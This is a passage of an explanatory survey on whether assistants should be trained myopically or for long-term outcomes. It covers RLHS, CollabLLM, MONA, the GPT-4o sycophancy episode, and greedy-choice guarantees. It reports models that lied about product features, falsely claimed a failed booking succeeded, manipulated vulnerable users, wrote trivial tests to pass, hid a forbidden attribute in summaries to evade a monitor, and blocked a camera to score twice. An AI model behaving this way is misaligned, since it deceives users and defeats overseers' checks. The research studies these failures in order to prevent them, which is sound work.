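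Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on single replies within real conversations. On a test built from 1,024 real conversations, it beat every assistant trained with a role-playing user, winning 57% to 63% of comparisons, and tied with the assistant trained on whole conversations with the realistic user. This test favours single-reply training because it scores only one reply, so an early question gets no credit for its later benefits. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the realistic user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the single-reply version.

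In this experiment, a realistic user mattered more than a long horizon. The results show that success with a role-playing user is weak evidence of success with real people. They don't directly contradict CollabLLM, which used a different model and reward and did help real people. Researchers continue to change the simulators. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives simulated users internal cognitive states, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains them to evaluate each reply from the user's point of view.

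### Ratings before and after the consequences

Even a whole conversation may be too short to judge advice, because the person hasn't acted on it yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with assistants that advised people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the assistant could see the features and prices of three products, but the customer, who might need a television with 8K resolution, had to ask about them.

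A language model played the customers and judged the service. The researchers trained some assistants on judgements made before the customer knew how the purchase had turned out, and others on what they call "hindsight" feedback, which was given after a simulation revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement.

They also calculated each decision's true value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

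As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose while true value fell below zero. The assistant learned to exaggerate and claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true value rose together.

The researchers then had 200 people try the shopping task, with half using each kind of assistant.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
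|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first row would have concluded that the assistants were about equally good.

Hindsight ratings help because an assistant can raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic. A false claim about a television's resolution, for example, raises the customer's expectations without improving the television. In RLHS, a model can simulate the outcome without access to the assistant's claims, so a lie can't make the product look better afterwards. The model may still get the outcome wrong for other reasons.

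These purchases had a clear result that people learned within minutes. The participants also worked from requirements the researchers gave them and read replies generated in advance. Career advice may have consequences that take years to appear and are much harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues say such cases need more adaptive simulations.

A related problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

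OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, standard tests generally looked good and a small group of users liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

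The episode shows that immediate approval can mislead a developer, but its cause is uncertain because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but an assistant may be able to manipulate that too.

### How a longer horizon can reward manipulation

Suppose honest advice earns a rating of 6 in every session. An assistant could instead discourage someone from consulting friends. This earns a rating of 5 today, but the person comes to depend on the assistant and rates it 8 in each later session. Over ten sessions, honest advice earns 60 points and encouraging dependence earns 5 + 9 × 8 = 77. Training on the total would therefore favour encouraging dependence, which training on today's rating alone would discourage.

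*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a two-turn version of this problem. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on feedback from simulated users. In one task, a user asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, then made a decision and continued the conversation. The researchers gave users who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.

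In another task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

The harm could also be hard to detect. In simulated therapy conversations, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were like this, it learned to recognise them and generally behaved well with everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training helped little. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

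These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so they are limited evidence about influence over weeks or months. The single-turn therapy conversations do show that a short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation if one manipulative reply earns a good rating. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that their advice task was unrealistic, because users always had a good experience after doing the harmful thing. The experiments show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

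### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the training horizon to prevent "multi-step reward hacking", in which an assistant earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. Encouraging users to depend on the assistant is an example, because the first step raises the reward only through later ratings.

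MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains the model to maximise only

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful action $a$ will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model therefore has no training incentive to prepare a trick for later unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

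In the trip example, buying the Friday fare earns 40 points at once, while asking about the day loses 5 points but its best continuation is worth 92. If the overseer valued the question's later benefits at more than 45 points, an assistant trained with MONA would learn to ask it. The overseer's estimate could be far too low and still lead to the right choice.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

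In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then to write programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to start as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve.

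In the loan test, the model summarised an application and then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of a personal characteristic that the model wasn't supposed to use, but the researchers had built the data so that using it would increase the reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in the wording of its summaries, and the monitor didn't catch it. With MONA, the characteristic didn't affect the decisions.

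Camera Dropbox is a simple game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used data released by Farquhar and colleagues to check the published difference between ordinary training and MONA. The agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA cheated in 0% and played as intended in 99.9%.

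Farquhar and colleagues also varied the training horizon in this game. With accurate approval, the agent played as intended when its horizon was one step and began to block the camera when its horizon was longer. With less accurate approval, it needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

### What MONA costs

MONA can prevent a model from learning a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who shared their first opinion wouldn't have approved the move. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward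 hacking. They developed MONA for more capable systems whose plans people might not be able to evaluate.

It is also unclear how developers can produce good approval at scale. Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with predictions from simple trained classifiers. The best version didn't cheat, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most used a single random seed. An agent that hasn't learned to play may also be unable to cheat, so the lack of cheating isn't strong evidence of safety.

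MONA doesn't prevent cheating that works in a single step. A flattering reply can win approval at once, so MONA wouldn't have solved the problem OpenAI described. The model also has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would have added, so a model may still pursue long-term goals it acquired in some other way.

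### Who should look ahead?

The evidence that short-sighted training makes assistants worse and the evidence that it makes them safer concern different sources of foresight.

| Training method | Who or what looks ahead | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single replies | The rater, if anyone | The model learns to please people now |
| CollabLLM | A simulation of the conversation | Real people behave differently |
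| RLHS | A simulation of the consequences | The simulation omits important consequences |
| Ordinary training on long-term reward | The trained model | The model finds a harmful way to earn reward |
| MONA | An overseer who predicts an action's usefulness | The overseer makes a mistake or the model persuades them |

An assistant trained one reply at a time can learn to ask questions and make preparations if the score includes their later benefits, which is why CollabLLM and MONA can both teach useful foresight. How safe the training is depends on whether that score comes from an outcome the model can influence or from an overseer's prediction.

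Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA lost its protection when approval depended on simulated outcomes. In one version of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the summary's approval score was the reward for that decision. The model again learned to hide information in the wording, this time to influence the fixed copy.

CollabLLM's reward comes from simulated conversations with the assistant itself. According to Farquhar and colleagues, if the simulation is accurate, approval based on simulating the AI's own later actions creates nearly the same incentives as ordinary long-term training. A more realistic simulated user could therefore make an assistant more helpful but also teach it how to influence real people.

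Farquhar and colleagues also criticise RLHS for using outcomes. They prefer to have overseers judge actions in advance and to deal with single-step problems such as sycophancy in other ways. But Liang and colleagues' results show that an assistant can distort advance judgements with false claims. Hindsight seems more suitable when someone can check the outcome independently, as with a television's resolution, and advance approval when the model could tamper with the measurement, as in Camera Dropbox.

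None of these studies compares the three methods on the same task, and no one seems to have independently replicated RLHS with human participants. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test MONA on conversations with people. In CollabLLM's user study, conversations averaged 28 minutes, too short to show whether people became dependent on the assistant.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for data on how people's preferences change over longer periods and training rewards based on that data. The data could show which replies people later regret. But if a developer used long-term ratings directly as a reward, the model might learn to change people's preferences instead of serving them.

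Using the data to help an overseer make better predictions would avoid rewarding the model directly for later ratings, but some risk would remain. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a skilled forecaster might notice hidden information in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the model was cheating. An overseer who relied on that forecast would then unknowingly approve the cheating.

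## How can one tell in advance whether greedy help will do?

A developer can make an assistant greedy about some actions and not others. For example, it can choose its questions one step at a time but plan carefully before it deletes a file. The tests below therefore apply to one kind of action at a time. They draw on separate results described earlier, and nobody seems to have tried them together as a checklist.

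### Five tests

| Test | Greedy choice suits the action if | Otherwise | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the step change the world or only reveal it? | It only reveals something | It may open or close later options | Score the state it leads to as well as the immediate reward |
| 2. Can it be undone, and at what cost? | Undoing it costs little | One mistake can lose almost everything | Make it reversible with a backup or a hold, or ask for confirmation |
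| 3. Do actions or answers have synergy? | Each is worth no more after the others than before | The first step of a good plan looks worthless | Use a score with diminishing returns, such as EC², or value several steps as a block |
| 4. Does the person reveal the goal without being asked? | Their own actions settle it in time | The assistant guesses, or waits for evidence that never comes | Compare asking with acting before each step |
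| 5. Can bad help be ignored? | Ignoring it takes almost no effort | Rejections waste time, or people accept mistakes | Offer help only when it is likely enough to be right |

The first tests are whether an action changes the world and whether that change can be undone, because the answers determine how much can be lost through one mistake. A developer can usually answer both from a description of the action. A greedy policy can still be suitable for an action that changes the world but is easy to undo, such as opening a door. If the change is permanent and could do serious harm, the action needs planning or confirmation, whatever the answers to the other tests.

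To look for synergy, a developer can compare the value of each pair of actions with the sum of their separate values, which means checking 190 pairs for twenty questions. This check would detect the two friends whose travel days matter only in combination. It would miss the three friends, because any two of their answers are worth nothing without the third.

The last two tests need observations of people. For the fourth, the timing of a prediction matters as much as its accuracy. The feeding robot that waited for a confident prediction got one only after people had done the hardest part themselves. For the fifth, a developer can plant some mistakes in a trial and count how many of them people accept. The overall acceptance rate isn't enough because it combines good and bad suggestions.

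### When a short-sighted rule is exactly optimal

Good answers to all five tests make greedy choice a reasonable bet, but they don't prove it optimal. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave conditions under which the best policy for a long task comes from solving a one-step problem:

- The reward on each step is the sum of a part $L(s)$ that depends only on the state and a part $K(a)$ that depends only on the action.
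- The probability of each next state depends on the action but not on the current state.
- The best action in the one-step problem is available again on every later step.

The one-step problem is to choose the action that maximises

$$K(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\,L(s').$$

This credits each action with its own reward and the value of the state it produces next. Under the first two conditions, the total reward is a fixed amount for the starting state plus one such term for each action. No action affects another action's term, so the assistant can maximise each term separately. The immediate-reward rule differs because it leaves out the value of the next state.

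Suppose an assistant keeps an office stocked with printer paper. Each week it chooses how many boxes will be on the shelf after the delivery. Next week's stock depends on that number and on how much people print, but not on what was there before the order. If the best level is always ten boxes, the assistant can order up to ten every week without planning ahead. The third condition can fail before a holiday. If the best level drops to four and seven boxes are left, the assistant can't reduce the stock by ordering, so it should have ordered less the week before.

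*Sequential Stochastic Optimization in Separable Learning Environments* (Bishop and White, 2021) extends the result to tasks with a hidden factor, such as how busy the office will be, provided the assistant's actions don't influence that factor or what the assistant learns about it. The best stock level then changes with the assistant's belief about the factor, but finding it is still a one-step problem. This condition is a strict version of the fourth test, because the assistant receives the same evidence whatever it does and so has no reason to act in order to learn.

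Köchel (1985), in *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”*, showed by example that Sobel's original conditions must be strengthened somewhat to ensure that a short-sighted policy is optimal from every starting state. *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* later identified further classes of suitable problems, with applications to investment and revenue management.

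Few real tasks meet such conditions exactly. Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, studies endless tasks in which the effects of states and actions are almost separate. If the departure from exact separation, $\varepsilon$, is small enough, always taking the action that is best in the exact case loses at most $C\varepsilon$ per step on average. The proof gives no general value for the constant $C$, which could be large. It also assumes that the process can always get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible steps.

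### Checking a greedy result afterwards

The 63% guarantee for diminishing returns describes the worst case. Once an assistant has picked a set $S$, a short calculation can give a better figure for the task at hand. *Adaptive Submodularity* explains that if $S^*$ is the best set of $k$ items, then

$$f(S^*)\le f(S)+\text{the sum of the }k\text{ largest gains still available}.$$

Here an item's gain is what it would add to $S$ by itself. The bound follows from the first two steps of the earlier proof of the 63% guarantee.

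Suppose an assistant picks three options that meet 60, 25 and 10 new needs in turn, for a total of 95. The best three remaining options would add 3, 2 and 1. No set of three can meet more than 95 + 6 = 101 needs, so the assistant has at least 94% of the best value, compared with the general guarantee of 70% for three picks.

The calculation gives a weaker guarantee when greedy choice has done badly. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, the greedy policy met 151 needs and left out an option that would have added 50. The upper limit is therefore 201, which guarantees only that the greedy policy met at least 75% of the maximum. The best pair meets 200, so the limit is almost exact here.

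The bound holds for any set, so a developer could also use it to check options that a language model or a person had picked. In the adaptive version, after any history of observations, no policy with $k$ more picks can add more, in expectation, than the sum of the $k$ largest expected gains. Averaging this sum over many simulated runs bounds how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best adaptive one.

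The check is unreliable without diminishing returns. Before either friend has been asked about their travel day, each answer alone would add 0 bits about whether the days differ. The formula would therefore give 0 bits as the most that two questions could add, but asking both friends would add 1 bit.

### Measuring how much synergy there is

A task with a little synergy doesn't lose the guarantee altogether. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the submodularity ratio, which compares what items add separately with what they add together:

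$$\gamma=\min_{L,S}\frac{\sum_{x\in S}\big[f(L\cup\{x\})-f(L)\big]}{f(L\cup S)-f(L)}.$$

(This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the discount factor.) The minimum is over every set $L$ the greedy policy might already have and every set $S$ of up to $k$ further items. Diminishing returns make the ratio at least 1, and synergy pushes it towards 0.

Das and Kempe studied how to choose $k$ measurements that together best predict some quantity. They proved that greedy choice explains at least a fraction $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the variation that the best $k$ measurements explain, where $\gamma$ is the submodularity ratio. This guarantees 63% when $\gamma$ is 1, 39% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.1.

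Suppose a thermometer's reading is the true temperature plus an independent error that varies just as much, and a second instrument measures only the error. The thermometer alone explains half the variation in temperature, and the second instrument alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, because subtracting the error leaves the true temperature. The ratio is (0.5 + 0)/1 = 0.5.

In experiments on two real data sets and an artificial one, the ratio was better than older measures, based on correlations between the measurements, at predicting how well greedy choice would do. It also helped explain why greedy choice often does well even when measurements are highly correlated. But calculating the ratio exactly means checking a huge number of combinations. Because it is the minimum over all of them, checking only a sample can show that it is low but not that it is high.

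Fujii and Sakaue (2019), in *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the ratio to assistants that see each result before the next pick. In place of a fixed set $S$, they consider any policy that makes up to $k$ more picks. They add up the current expected gain of each item, weighted by the probability that the policy picks it, and divide by what the whole policy is expected to add. If the smallest such ratio is $\gamma$, then $\ell$ greedy picks achieve at least

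$$1-e^{-\gamma\ell/k}$$

of the value of the best adaptive policy with $k$ picks, provided that extra picks never lower the expected value.

In one of their examples, a customer reads exactly one of two newsletters, each with probability 1/2. An advertisement in either has a 50% chance of reaching the customer, but if the first fails, the second is certain to succeed, so returns can increase. A policy that tries one newsletter and then, if necessary, the other always reaches the customer. It uses the first newsletter every time and the second half the time, so the weighted sum is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The ratio is also 0.75, and the guarantee for two picks is 53%.

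Fujii and Sakaue proved that the ratio is at least $(k+1)/2k$ for a broad class of advertising problems like this one. It therefore never drops below one half, so greedy choice achieves at least 39% of the best value however many picks there are.

### When the order matters

The ratios assume that only the final set of items counts. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2015), in *Bounding the Greedy Strategy in Finite-Horizon String Optimization*, study sequences of actions whose value can depend on their order. They require that an extra action never lower the value, and that an action add no more to a sequence than to any opening part of that sequence.

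They also limit the damage that early greedy steps can do. Suppose an assistant takes $i$ greedy steps out of $K$ and then switches to the remaining $K-i$ steps of the best sequence. The result must be worth at least

$$\frac iK f(G_i)+\Big(1-\frac iK\Big)f(O_K),$$

where $f(G_i)$ is the value of the greedy steps alone and $f(O_K)$ the value of the best full sequence. Under these conditions, greedy choice again achieves at least 63% of the best value. A step that ruins the rest of the best plan, such as deleting a file that the plan needs, can violate the last condition.

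The earlier *String Submodular Functions with Curvature Constraints* (2013) uses a related condition. It shows that greedy choice achieves at least half of the best value if returns diminish and the greedy sequence followed by the best one is worth at least as much as the best one alone. Liu and colleagues' version has the advantage of involving only sequences within the task's length limit.

Their guarantee improves when early greedy steps only slightly reduce the value of later ones. They measure this reduction with a "curvature" $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and prove that greedy choice achieves at least $(1-e^{-\eta})/\eta$ of the best sequence's value. This is 63% at a curvature of 1, 79% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.1. However, the definition of $\eta$ includes the best sequence's value, so a developer who could calculate $\eta$ exactly would already know how well greedy choice does.

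The conditions are more useful when a developer can prove them from simple facts about a task. For example, suppose an assistant passes a job from one agent to another until one of them completes it. Liu and colleagues show that the 63% guarantee holds if every agent has at least a 50% chance of success at every stage. They also show that it holds for a simple problem of measuring two quantities, provided the measurements never become more precise over time.

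When all the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the information gained from a measurement doesn't depend on the result. A developer can therefore compare greedy choice with other plans before taking any measurements. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (Liu, Chong and Scharf, 2012) uses such a model to find conditions under which greedy choice is exactly optimal, and cases where it isn't.

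### Simulating the greedy policy

If a developer can simulate the task, a method called rollout tests the greedy policy more directly. Bertsekas (2010), in *Rollout Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, describes the general method, which works as follows with a greedy policy:

1. For each action available now, simulate taking it and then following the greedy policy to the end.
2. Take the action with the best final result.
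3. Repeat from the new state.

Rollout never does worse than the greedy policy if the simulation is exact and the greedy policy always breaks ties in the same way. One of the actions rollout simulates is the greedy policy's own choice, and its score is what the greedy policy would earn. Rollout takes the action with the highest score, so it does at least as well, and the same is true at every later step. When results are random, rollout averages the scores over many simulated runs, and too few runs can lead it to choose a worse action.

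Bertsekas illustrates the benefit of rollout with a branching maze in which some passages are blocked. A greedy searcher takes any open passage it can see. When two are open, rollout follows the greedy route from each before choosing. With 20 levels, the greedy searcher takes roughly 20 steps, rollout 400 and an exact solution 20 million. In random mazes, rollout is more likely than the greedy searcher to get through, by a factor that grows with the number of levels.

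In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) says the method's main difficulty is the time simulation takes. One remedy is to stop each simulation early and estimate the rest.

Rollout gives a lower limit on what the best policy could earn. An all-knowing benchmark, or oracle, gives an upper limit. Bishop and White prove this for their class of problems by pointing out that the all-knowing planner could follow any policy that an ordinary one could. So

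$$\text{greedy}\le\text{rollout}\le\text{best possible}\le\text{all-knowing}.$$

If the greedy policy is close to the all-knowing benchmark, it is good enough. If rollout does much better than the greedy policy, the greedy policy falls short of the best possible policy by at least the difference between the two.

The result is unclear when greedy and rollout score the same and the benchmark scores far higher. In the treasure hunt with three cards and 100 boxes, greedy choice succeeds 4% of the time, while the benchmark and a planner that reads all three cards always succeed. Rollout doesn't help, because turning over one card and then continuing greedily succeeds only 3% of the time. But if the cards were unrelated to the treasure, greedy, rollout and the benchmark would all get the same scores, and 4% would be the best possible success rate. Only a deeper search or a test for synergy can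 distinguish the two cases.

### The trip from start to finish

Suppose the trip-booking assistant has three turns left, gives Friday a probability of 60%, and faces the same rewards and fees as before.

The five tests give different answers for different actions. Asking a question only reveals information, though it takes time. The hold changes the world, but it is refundable and can waste at most its 3-point fee. Buying the fixed fare is irreversible, and choosing the wrong day is 150 points worse than choosing the right one. Buying also has synergy with asking, because the answer makes the purchase worth more.

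The assistant can therefore choose its questions greedily, as long as it scores them by decision value. Asking about the day is still worth the 5-point penalty by that score, but asking about the seat is not. The assistant can judge the hold in the same way, by comparing the 3-point fee with the 8-point rise it prevents while the person answers.

With the fixed fare, the assistant needs to plan ahead. If the chance of Friday is $p$, buying the Friday fare at once is worth $100p-50(1-p)=150p-50$ points. Holding, asking and then buying is worth 100 − 3 − 5 = 92 points whichever day the person wants. The assistant should therefore buy without asking only if $p$ is above 94.7%. The search for Friday hotels described earlier raises $p$ to 88%, which isn't enough. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 97%, and the assistant could then buy at once.

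Rollout can check this reasoning. The table shows the value of each first action when the assistant then follows one of two simple rules.

| First action | Then maximise immediate reward | Then ask if the day is unknown, and buy |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the Friday fare | 40 | 40 |
| Ask which day | 87 | 87 |
| Hold a refundable fare | 37 | 92 |
| Wait | 32 | 79 |

An assistant that follows the immediate-reward rule alone buys the Friday fare and earns 40 points. With rollout based on that rule, it asks first and earns 87. The best achievable score lies between 87 and the all-knowing benchmark of 100, so the immediate-reward rule loses between 47 and 60 points. The QMDP score of 97 is a tighter upper limit, which narrows the loss to between 47 and 57. The true loss is 52.

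Rollout based on the better rule in the last column places the hold first and earns 92. It can't be more than 5 points below the best possible policy, and in fact it is optimal.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these figures come from one model of the person, so they can be consistent and still be wrong. Some errors do little harm here. If the true chance of Friday is 40% instead of 60%, buying the Friday fare at once is worth only 10 points, but the plan to hold, ask and buy is still worth 92.

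An error about how people answer is more serious. Suppose the person misunderstands the question 20% of the time and names the wrong day, but the model treats every answer as correct. The plan earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 − 8 = 62 points on average, while the simulation still predicts 92. If fewer than about 65% of answers were correct, buying the Friday fare at once would be better than following the plan. If the person actually meant Thursday evening, the greedy policy, rollout and the "all-knowing" benchmark would all leave out the right day.

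More simulated runs won't reveal such errors. A developer needs to compare the model's predictions with what real people do, or at least rerun the test with a differently built simulated user. Such a rerun exposed the weakness of the assistant Suh and colleagues trained with a role-playing user.

Confirmation gives some protection when the model may be wrong. Suppose the assistant uses a fourth turn to show the exact date and the no-refund condition before it buys. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted 39% of faulty plans unchanged. If they catch wrong dates at the corresponding rate of 61% and never reject a right one, the plan's value rises from 62 points to about 75. At that rate, a confirmation that takes 5 points off the plan's value is worthwhile whenever the chance of having the wrong day is above about 5.5%.
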